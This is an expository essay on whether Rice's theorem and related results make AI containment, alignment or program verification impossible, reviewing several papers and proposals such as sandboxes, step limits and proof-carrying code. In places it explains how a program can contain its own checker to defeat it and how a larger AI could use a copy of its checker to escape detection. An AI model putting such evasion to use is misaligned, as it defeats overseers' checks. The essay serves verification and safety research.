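Suppose T is a million, and d needs 10 steps to carry out one step of the checker. If the checker reaches a verdict in 50,000 steps, d has the verdict by about step 500,000 and has time to make it wrong. If the verdict is "allowed", d performs the forbidden operation within the limit, and if it is "forbidden", d never performs it. The checker can be right only if it takes nearly 100,000 steps or more, so that d runs out of time to act on the verdict. The correct verdict is then "allowed", because d does nothing forbidden within the limit.

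In general, a checker that is always right must run for at least about T/c steps on d, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. Setting the limit T to a trillion adds only about 40 bits to d, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight simple checkers, with limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for all T steps was right every time and took T + 1 steps. Another ran it for T/2 steps and then allowed it, and the program performed the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3. The other six, including one that searched the code for the name of the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin, were also wrong at every limit about the programs built against them.

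Therefore, no check made before a program runs can always give the right answer and also be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. A check can still be faster on most programs, or on all of them if it is allowed to sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

The argument has a practical limit because d has to contain the checker. The checkers in the experiment were small, so d was only a few hundred characters long. If the checker is a neural network with ten billion 16-bit weights, d needs a 20-gigabyte copy of them. An agent that can submit at most a megabyte of code, and cannot call the checker from inside its program, cannot submit d. In that case, the theorem does not rule out a fast checker being right about every program the agent can submit, though the checker may well make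 mistakes other than the one on d.

### Programs with limited memory

Pérez-Acle applies the same construction to programs with only m bits of memory. Such a program has at most 2^m states, so "never" amounts to "not within 2^m steps". With T set to 2^m, the theorem shows that the checker needs at least about 2^m steps. For a program with only 100 bits of memory, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

This bound applies to a checker that must be right about every program under a limit of 2^m steps, including programs with more than m bits of memory. The program d that forces the checker to take that long has short code, but it may need much more than m bits of memory to run the checker. The proof therefore doesn't show that checking only programs with m bits of memory takes 2^m steps. If it did, it would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE, because a machine can check a short program with m bits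 of memory using memory polynomial in m. Pérez-Acle's summary, that "a finite machine is not a feasible one", is stronger than the time bound supports for programs limited to m bits of memory.

A second bound applies to m-bit programs. A checker that is always right about them must use more than m − c bits of memory, where c is a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise, a program that ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of the checker's answer would fit into m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. If the programs may use 8 gigabytes, a checker with short code cannot use much less than 8 gigabytes.

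This takes a modest amount of memory. A checker can run the program while counting its steps up to 2^m, which takes about m bits for the program and another m for the counter. Slightly more than 16 gigabytes would therefore be enough to check 8-gigabyte programs, although the full count would take too long to finish in practice.

### How often random programs are hard to check

All these proofs rely on specially built programs. To see how ordinary programs compare, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a simple machine with a few registers that each store a whole number. The sample included 200,000 programs of each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of the 2.2 million were unsafe.

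The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and allowed it if the forbidden operation had not occurred by then. The test missed more unsafe programs as the programs got longer. For programs of 24 instructions, the longest in the experiment, it missed these shares:

| Horizon | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
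| 128 steps | None |

At a horizon of 64, the test missed two programs across all lengths, and at horizons of 128 or more it missed none. At every length, half of the unsafe programs identified in the experiment had performed the forbidden operation by step 6. Pérez-Acle concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical.

Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove all its errors. At every horizon from 64 to 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the confidential programs, depending on their length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run had published more values than the other, so the test treated the difference as a leak.

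These results are good evidence about random instruction sequences, but they provide little evidence about code from a capable model. A random sequence has no purpose, and usually nothing in it delays the forbidden operation until a particular moment. The experiment also made long delays unlikely, because an instruction could load only the numbers 0 to 7. In Pérez-Acle's design for a delayed violation, a program counts down from d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3, so counting down from 7 delays it only until step 17. A model that writes Python can replace the 7 with a billion, or make the program wait for a date or a particular customer's name.

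The experiment also left out every program whose status its methods could not settle, and those may include the most difficult ones. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave or how often adversarial programs occur. The results could understate or overstate how hard agents' programs are to verify. Programmers, and models trained on their code, tend to write programs that others can follow, which may make those programs easier to verify than random instructions.

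### What a checker can still guarantee

A checker can be useful without giving a correct verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a checker must accept from those that it may accept. The checker needs a set that includes every program it must accept and no forbidden ones, and it must be able to tell whether a program belongs to that set. For example, if the only programs anyone needs are those that load a number and return it, the checker can recognise them by their text and refuse everything else.

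Linux does something similar on a much larger scale with eBPF, a system that lets users run small extension programs inside the kernel. Its verifier accepts only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Programmers have to write their code so that the verifier can prove it safe.

Such a policy rejects some compliant programs, and a cruder test rejects more. Pérez-Acle classified every machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states, and compared the correct answers with those of a checker that accepts a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The checker never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five, because larger machines more often contain a forbidden operation that they never reach. For confidentiality, a checker that accepts only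 machines that never publish anything accepted 35.3 per cent of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five. Better analysis can accept more programs. Sound methods certified 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions for safety.

However good its analysis, a sound checker fails to accept infinitely many safe programs, and one of them is only slightly longer than the checker. This program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound checker cannot accept any such evidence, so the program searches forever and is safe. Someone who trusts the checker could add this program to the accepted set by hand, but the extended checker would then miss another program built the same way. Missing these programs does little harm, because nobody needs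 them in practice.

Step limits are also in everyday use. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by strangers, gives every transaction a budget of "gas" that its computation uses up. Nobody has to determine in advance whether a program halts, because it stops when the gas runs out. Running the program is therefore enough to find out what it will do from a given starting point, although a program can still do plenty of damage in a few steps.

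A third possibility is proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a proof of its safety and the checker only has to verify the proof. Whoever writes the program does the hard work of finding the proof. This suits AI agents that can write both programs and proofs. An agent that cannot find a proof can rewrite the program until it finds one.

The proof establishes the property only as someone has written it down. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. The statement should have required two primes to add up to the target, but it used a subtraction that gives 0 when the result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 therefore passed for every even target from 6 on, including 20. All six checks of the proof succeeded,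 because the proof was valid for the statement as written. Whoever checks an agent's program should therefore supply the safety property and never accept the agent's wording of it.

To decide whether the impossibility theorems apply to a particular system, Pérez-Acle proposes three questions:

1. Can the agent write programs for any computation at all, and may those programs run indefinitely?
2. Does the rule concern what the program visibly does, and not how its text is written?
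3. Must a machine be able to check the evidence for every verdict?

The theorems about unlimited running time apply only if all three answers are yes. For a coding agent whose Python programs must stop after an hour, the first answer is no, so the theorem about time limits applies instead. But the limit has to cover everything the program causes to run. If the program can schedule another one for next week, or save a script that a colleague later runs, stopping it after an hour does not limit what its code can do. A checker can exactly enforce a ban on importing a certain library, because the ban concerns the program's text, but the program may do what the library does in another way. If the people in charge are content with a second model's opinion of the code, the third answer is no. The theorems do not rule out such a review, but the only assurance that it is right is the second model's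 past accuracy.

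## Arguments that containment or alignment is undecidable

Several writers on AI safety reason from Rice's theorem to the conclusion that nobody can verify an AI system. Most versions of the argument share the same core:

1. An AI system is a program.
2. Safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.
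4. Therefore, nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.

The first premise is true of any AI that runs on a computer, and the third is a theorem. The second needs fixing, because whether a program harms anyone also depends on its surroundings. A program that prints "open" is harmless if the word only appears on a screen, but it could drown people if it controls the gates of a dam. Specifying in advance which outputs or actions count as harmful fixes the premise for the purposes of this argument.

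The step to the conclusion fails. The conclusion is about one AI system, while the theorem is about methods that work for every program. To close the gap, the argument needs a further premise, that anyone who checks an AI system must be able to check every program. Four works defend some version of this premise:

- Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could run any program.
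- Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, let the AI system itself be any program.
- *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, relies on the ability of language models to simulate any Turing machine.
- Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider language models that can receive or write any program.

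### A superintelligence that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could contain a superintelligence by predicting what it will do. Harm(R, D) is their notation for the question of whether running program R on input D, a description of the state of the world, harms humans. An algorithm called Control blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no.

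The argument that no algorithm can answer the question for every program and input starts with an arbitrary Turing machine T and input I. It then constructs a program that runs T on I, followed by a routine called HarmHumans. As in the launch-code example, this program harms humans if and only if T halts.

So far the result is only about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its programming language contains a harmful operation. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". This version asks about a single program with infinitely many inputs, which can be an undecidable question.

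The ability to simulate every program is not enough to make harm undecidable. The proof assumes that running a Turing machine T on input I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. A system that only simulated isolated Turing machines would therefore be universal and never harm anyone. For harm to be undecidable, the superintelligence must also carry out the harmful commands in programs it receives. Anyone who knows that a system does this already knows that it is unsafe, even though no algorithm can determine which of its inputs will lead to harm.

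The definition of containment is also unusually strict, because a control strategy has to stop every harmful action and allow all the others. A sealed box that lets nothing out would protect everyone, but it would not count as containment because it also stops harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that never errs in either direction. Alfonseca and colleagues object to sealed boxes because they would forgo the benefits of superintelligence. That is a good objection, but it has nothing to do with computability.

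They add that the best one can hope for in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. This follows only if the checker has to answer yes or no for every program. A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe never approves a harmful one, but it also rejects some safe ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that developers could avoid the problem by building only programs of a restricted kind. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input, since otherwise it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The point about language is weak, because the seL4 team proved its kernel correct even though it was written in C, which can express any computation if memory is unlimited. The point about inputs is more serious, because nobody can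 list every state of the world. But an invariant can cover unlisted inputs, as it does for the mail program.

The paper uses Busy Beaver machines as an example. In 2021, nobody had settled whether about 40 machines with only five states would ever halt. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence with far more states must be harder to judge. Researchers have since settled the five-state case. The number of states is also a poor guide to how hard a machine is to predict, since a program that prints a dictionary has millions of states but is easy to predict.

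The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It points out that people use smartphones every day without proof that no app will start a nuclear war, and that no app has done so. It concedes that computability theory cannot tell us whether we can be equally confident about a superintelligence.

### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

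CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and therefore assumed that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs. It replies that engineers could build an AI that does not. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so even an AI that outperforms humans at everything they routinely do would not need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the calculations they do.

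The first objection alone defeats the simple argument from Rice's theorem. The second shows that developers could build systems that don't meet the extra assumption, but they mostly haven't. Coding agents write and run programs of all kinds, and much of their value comes from this. Their developers can still limit what those programs can do, for example with a sandbox and a time limit.

Preventing an AI from running arbitrary programs would also not make it easy to verify. A network that reads a short input and answers in a single pass runs no arbitrary programs, yet proving it safe may take more computation than is available. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences and considers this a major source of risk. It also remarks that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, which is plausible for ordinary software, but an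 attacker would make that effort.

### A judge for every output

Melo and colleagues separate two problems. Outer alignment means specifying an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means making sure that the AI system pursues it. They assume that outer alignment has been solved with a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

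The proof that no verifier can sort all programs into aligned and misaligned ones uses the same construction as Pérez-Acle, but without the clock. A program contains the verifier and runs it on the program's own code, then acts misaligned if the verdict is "aligned" and aligned if the verdict is "misaligned".

The proof requires a class of AI systems that can run any program, because the program must contain and run the verifier. Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" and do not claim that verification is impossible for every AI system. A network of fixed size that reads L bits always halts, so one can run it on all 2^L inputs and give each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues describe this case as decidable but intractable. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, L is 784, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

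For networks that are linear within each of many regions of the input space, one suggested shortcut is to check the regions instead of the individual inputs. This can save a lot of work, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially, and the judge would have to rule on a whole region at once.

A better suggestion is to run the judge on each output, rather than verify the network, and return a harmless standard reply if the judge rejects the output. The judge then accepts everything that leaves the system, whatever the network does. This works for any model that always halts, so the undecidability of alignment for arbitrary programs does not prevent building an aligned one.

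Melo and colleagues acknowledge that all the difficulty then lies in the judge. A perfect judge cannot exist for some kinds of output. If a model writes Python programs, for example, Rice's theorem rules out a judge that rejects exactly those that would ever do something forbidden. A working judge would also have to reject some harmless programs.

### Does halting make alignment decidable?

An agent may call a language model indefinitely, leaving no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that always halt. The surrounding software could stop the system after a set number of steps, or a parameter inside the model could force it into a final state after some time. They argue that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other properties become decidable.

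The claim that halting makes such questions decidable is false in general. Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, but Rice showed in a separate remark that questions about the set of values a program outputs remain undecidable even when every program halts on every input. The encoders that Sälzer and colleagues studied halt after a single pass, but when inputs can have any length, no algorithm can determine for each of the idealised encoders whether it accepts anything. The question becomes decidable when inputs are limited as well as steps. A deterministic agent that takes at most 1,000 steps and reads b bits at each can receive at most 2^(1000b) different sequences of input, and an algorithm could in principle try them all. The networks in the paper have inputs of fixed length, so the conclusion does hold for them.

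Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a finite limit can be useless in practice. They recommend limits nearer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2^1,000,000, and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion per second. They answer the objection that real computers have finite memory by arguing that verifying any computer would take a much larger one, which is a separate argument.

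They also propose giving the system a utility function that subtracts a penalty for running time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward. But this stops the system only if it maximises that function, and whether a system pursues the objective it was given is the inner alignment problem again. A step counter outside the model limits running time without depending on the model's objective.

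### A Turing machine inside a language model

*The hard problem of hard alignment* applies the argument to one narrow rule, that a language model must never write a sentence advocating violence. Suppose an oracle could tell, for every language model and prompt, whether the model will ever break the rule. For any Turing machine T and input x, we can build a language model that simulates T on x, writing a harmless sentence after each step and one advocating violence if T halts. The oracle could then determine whether T halts on x.

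This needs a new model for every machine and input. Each model must also keep track of T's tape, however long it gets. The post refers to two proofs that language models can do this, by Pérez and colleagues and by Schuurmans, and Li and Wang have since given another. They have different requirements:

| Where the tape is stored | Window | Precision | Outside memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a log of generated tokens (Pérez and colleagues) | Grows with the number of steps | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | None |
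| In the window, as a queue (Li and Wang) | Grows with the length of tape used | Constant | None |
| In a separate memory (Schuurmans) | Constant | Constant | Unlimited |

Every row requires some resource to grow without limit. If the window and precision are fixed and there is no outside memory, the simulation fails on long runs. If each step is recorded in a ten-token sentence, a window of a million tokens holds 100,000 steps. After that, the model loses what T wrote earlier, so it may write the violent sentence when T would not have halted, or fail to write it when T would have. The oracle's answer then no longer establishes whether T halts.

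Random sampling causes a further difficulty. If every token has a positive probability, the model can write a violent sentence whatever T does, so the oracle can always answer "yes."

The post concludes that perfectly reliable alignment is "mathematically provably impossible", but a model that can only choose among a hundred harmless sentences is a counterexample. The post does acknowledge that most alignment researchers do not aim for perfection, and it supports work that makes bad behaviour less likely.

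### Filtering programs

Companies often filter what passes between a language model and its users. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish filters that search for fixed strings, such as slurs on a list, from semantic filters, which classify text by its meaning. They apply Rice's theorem to texts that describe programs. If a provider permits some kinds of program behaviour and forbids others, such as the behaviour of malware, no algorithm can determine for every program text whether the program behaves as permitted. Therefore, no filter on a model's inputs or outputs can always be right about code.

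This result does not extend to harmful text in general. Rice's theorem applies to questions about what a program computes, and whether a message contains a threat is not such a question. A filter for threats may still work badly for other reasons, such as sarcasm or unfamiliar slang.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that even for code the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because text length and computer memory are both limited. Both limits matter, because a short text can still describe a program like the 215-state machine if memory is unlimited.

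They point to virus detection, where attackers work constantly to evade the detectors, as evidence that the task is hard anyway. This supports their warning better than the theorem does, but the evidence comes from filters that have to let most programs through. A provider that blocks any code it cannot prove harmless does not face the same difficulty, though its users would lose a lot of useful code.

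### From "no general procedure" to "impossible"

Writers often cite Rice's theorem, or a paper based on it, for claims it does not support, such as the claim that nobody can prove a particular AI system safe or the claim that no AI system can be safe.

The containment paper's wording changed before publication. The abstract of the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), describes simulating a superintelligence as "theoretically (and practically) infeasible". The 2021 abstract makes this claim stronger by replacing "infeasible" with "impossible". But the 2021 version is narrower in other places. It has "total containment" where the preprint has "containment", and it adds that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable.

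In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list impossibility theorems in a table that records whether each has been proven and under what conditions. For example, one law of control theory holds "under perfect information and infinite speed". The table lists "uncontainability", the conclusion that Alfonseca and colleagues argued for, as proven without conditions, although their proof requires a superintelligence that can run arbitrary programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems have hidden assumptions that limit their use, but they still conclude that results of this type rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. However, a proof about one program can still be a complete guarantee if its assumptions hold.

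Many popular summaries went further, according to CSER, and presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER remarks, there would be little point in funding formal verification or AI safety research.

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* makes the same error. It discusses whether one AI could read another's source code and work out how it makes decisions. It correctly states the theorem as a limit on analysing arbitrary programs, but then infers that an AI cannot reliably analyse even its own code, which is a single program. One reply points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts. Another mentions programming languages such as Idris and Coq, whose automatic checks accept only programs that are sure to halt. These checks avoid conflict with Turing's theorem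 by also rejecting some programs that would halt.

The strongest claim is in the journal article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, where Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and that perfect alignment is therefore "mathematically unattainable". But an undecidable question still has a true answer in each case. A system might be perfectly aligned even if no one can prove it, and other systems might be provably aligned.

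The article recommends accepting misalignment and letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. In its experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, and agents with contrarian instructions tried to change the others' opinions. The contrarian agents succeeded more often with open models than with proprietary ones. These results are evidence about how easily models change their stated opinions, but not about undecidability. Every debate was limited to 50 comments or 45 minutes, so the experimenters could find out what the agents would do by running it to the end. The experiments also did not test whether a more varied group of agents prevents serious harm.

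### Choosing which systems to build

The theorem can also support the opposite recommendation. If no method can verify every program, developers can restrict themselves to programs they can verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues reach this conclusion in their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose starting with a few components that are proven to be aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. The 2025 version adds that their undecidability argument supports the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

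Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to consist only of proof-carrying code. An AI may write the code and its proof of safety, but people write the specification and the proof checker. Chips would run only programs that have a valid proof. The checker can be simple even when people can't understand the proof. One existing checker for mathematical proofs is about 300 lines of Python.

Designers need only one good program and a proof for it, not a method that works for all programs, so Rice's theorem does not stop them. The verified kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert show that this approach works for conventional software of moderate size. Finding proofs has also become much easier since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of known theorems. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

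Their argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI is less convincing. They reason that because even the largest computer has finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may well find out how. The first part is right, because every true safety claim about a finite machine has a proof, but that proof may be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system has a flaw, and developers need systems whose proofs are short enough to find and check.

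### Networks that come out of training

Choosing which system to build is harder with a trained network, because developers pick its architecture, data and training method, but an automatic procedure sets its billions of weights. The architecture alone can guarantee some simple properties. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and a final function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability. But a property such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" depends on the weights, which developers do not choose with the aim of making that property provable.

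For a network with fixed precision and a bounded input, the obstacle to verification is the amount of computation it requires, not undecidability. Designing a system so that its properties can be proved avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, but does not by itself reduce that computation.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" to verify. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then replace the networks with conventional code. Either an AI would write the code directly, or researchers would extract the algorithm from the trained weights. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the strength of networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned.

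There is little evidence so far that this will work for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that conventional methods beat networks at filling in values between data points in a few dimensions, but this is a much simpler task than conversation or programming. Even for the one-layer transformers that Gross and colleagues analysed, shorter proofs usually came with weaker guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, and that by then it might be too late.

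*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a way to keep using a neural network. Its framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves the specification holds or puts a reliable limit on the probability of failure. The verifier can check the AI's output instead of the AI itself, in which case the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network was produced or whether anyone understands it.

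One of the paper's examples is translating software from C to Rust. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier has to prove that it behaves like the original and lacks certain security flaws. If the proof fails, nobody uses the translation, and the model can try again. The guarantee holds even if the language model is entirely untrustworthy. This is the best case for trained networks, because people can inspect the output before running it and can state most of what they want from it precisely.

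Advice from a chatbot is much harder to check. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and "harm" has borderline cases. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then have to look inside the network again to find out what it believes.

Even with a clear specification, a proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that a 1,000-step plan will succeed.

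Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe "would still be impossible". In support, it quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible because physicists may revise the laws that a proof relies on, and because a provable design might need far too much computation. Both are reasons to expect difficulty, but neither proves impossibility or concerns undecidability.

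Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about physics by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI planning an attack only needs to foresee the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's model of the world may also be encoded in its weights and be no easier to inspect than the rest of the network.

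## Arguments meant to hold for finite machines

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm can in principle determine what any of them will do. They argue that this is little help to an engineer, because proving a property of one computer requires a much larger computer, and proving anything about that computer requires a larger one still. There is therefore always a computer whose properties nobody has proved.

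### Does checking a computer take a larger one?

Melo and colleagues offer no separate theorem for this regress. They rely on their main construction, a program that contains its own verifier and does the opposite of the verdict, and note that such a program needs a computer at least as powerful as the verifier's. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved a more precise statement while asking why people cannot foresee their own decisions. He considered programs that must answer yes or no within T steps, where failing to answer counts as no. He showed that any method that predicts all such programs' answers must sometimes take longer than T steps. His proof, like Pérez-Acle's for checkers, uses a program that does the opposite of the prediction.

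Slightly more than twice the memory of the machine being checked is enough for the checker, although the check may take far too long to finish. Lloyd also overstates the result when he writes that anyone predicting a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof shows only that a general method must sometimes do so. For example, a person who thinks for an hour about every invitation and always declines is easy to predict.

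The regress also fails for many properties of particular machines. Suppose a computer with eight gigabytes of memory controls the traffic lights at a crossing through a single wire. A signal on the wire turns the north–south lights green. The east–west lights get the same signal through a gate that reverses it, so they are green only when the wire carries no signal. If the wiring works, both sets of lights can never be green together, whatever is in the computer's memory. Anyone can check this by examining the gate, without a second computer.

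A small program can check a proof found by a large computer, so nobody has to verify the large computer or build a larger one to check it. A short proof checker like the one Tegmark and Omohundro mention can handle proofs from machines of any size, if the proofs are short enough to read. People still have to trust the checker and its axioms, but that assumption does not grow with the machine.

Melo and colleagues could reply that the checker may not get to choose easy cases. An AI system larger than its checker could contain a copy of the checker and use it to escape detection. A checker that must give a verdict on every system of that size will be wrong about some of them. But a checker can instead decline to approve a system, as a sound checker does when it has no proof. The regress therefore limits how many safe systems a small checker can approve, but it does not show that the approved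 ones are unsafe.

### Safety on every finite machine

Another argument is that, although every AI system runs on a finite machine, there are infinitely many possible finite machines. A proof of safety for one computer may no longer hold when its owner doubles the memory or connects it to other computers. A fully general guarantee would have to cover all finite machines and surroundings. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general algorithm for questions of this form.

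The theorem concerns finite structures and first-order sentences. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as the people in a room and who points at whom. A first-order sentence describes a structure using "and", "or", "not", "every object" and "some object". Here is an example:

If everybody points at exactly one person, and no two people point at the same person, then everybody has someone pointing at them.

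If each person in a finite room points at one person, and no two point at the same person, then everyone is pointed at. This fails for an endless row of people numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each pointing at the next, because nobody points at number 0. The claim that everyone is pointed at under these conditions can be written as a first-order sentence, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

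The proof uses records of computations, much like the tilings that Sälzer and colleagues used for transformers. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that is true in a structure only if the structure is a complete record of M running until it halts. The sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts. If a sentence is false in some finite structure, a search through larger and larger structures will find a counterexample, but no method can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

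The theorem thus depends on structures of unlimited size. A deployed model runs on hardware of a known size, and for any one finite structure an algorithm can check a sentence by going through the objects. Even a guarantee for every machine with at most a terabyte of memory covers only finitely many cases. Undecidability also requires infinitely many sentences. If the software and the safety rule are both fixed, whether the rule holds on all finite hardware is a single question, and someone may be able to prove the answer. The traffic-light proof, for example, works for any amount of memory.

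Someone who makes this argument can still claim that checking takes too much computation, because checking even one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard if the specification can be any sentence. That result describes how the work grows as specifications get longer, and it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P is smaller than PSPACE. It doesn't establish how much computation is needed to check one specification on one machine.

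### Systems that rewrite themselves

A better reply is that an AI system might modify itself. A proof about the current version may not apply to later ones, so a lasting guarantee seems to require knowing in advance whether updates will preserve safety. For programs with unlimited memory, no algorithm can determine this in every case, even if the programs are safe now.

To see why, suppose the rule is that a program must print "OK" on input 0, and the update makes the program do on input 0 what it previously did on input 1. Consider programs that print "OK" immediately on input 0, but on input 1 first run some Turing machine M on some input w and then print "OK". All of these programs satisfy the rule before the update. After the update, each one satisfies it if and only if its M halts on its w.

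This is a real limit on predicting updates, but it applies only if an update can activate a computation of any length. If every version has to fit on the same hardware, the model and its update procedure together form one finite machine. A network with ten billion 16-bit weights has about 10 to the power of 48 billion possible settings. If the updates are deterministic and use no outside data, an algorithm could in principle check every version the system will ever become. Bounding the size therefore removes the undecidability, but nobody could carry out that check by brute force.

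Checking updates one at a time is more practical. The old version keeps running until a checker has accepted a proof that the new one obeys the rule. If the first version is safe, then every later version that runs is also safe. Nobody has to predict which updates the system will propose. Because of the undecidability result, the checker will refuse some safe updates for which it has no proof.

Under this procedure, a new version must wait to start work until the check is complete, because nothing guarantees its safety before then. The system must also be unable to rewrite the checker or the mechanism that enforces its results. But the checker can be much simpler than the AI, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding it. This also answers a variant of the regress in which every AI needs a supervisor at least as capable as itself, which then needs its own supervisor.

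For today's large networks, the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody has a proof for the first version. Developers test each new version instead, and good results for one version are only weak evidence about the next.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but never all three. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. A verifier that approves everything is complete and tractable, one that approves nothing is sound and tractable, and solvers such as Reluplex are sound and complete but can take exponential time.

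To show that no verifier has all three, Agarwal combines three results:

- Verifying feedforward networks is NP-hard.
- Verifying Turing-complete transformers is undecidable, by Rice's theorem.
- A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere.

Agarwal concedes that the undecidability result does not cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision and so are not strictly Turing-complete. NP-hardness does apply to classes of finite networks, but Agarwal is wrong to claim that it applies to every alignment property that some networks have and others lack. For example, running a network once settles whether it gives an acceptable answer to one particular prompt.

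The third result is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of the inputs, which means θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who never tries an input in that range cannot tell them apart.

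But a tester who knows the rule would try 0.05, where the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal's general bound excludes this by setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the inputs. A verifier that can read the system can compare θ with 0.05 without running any tests. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof treats the verifier as if it saw only the outputs.

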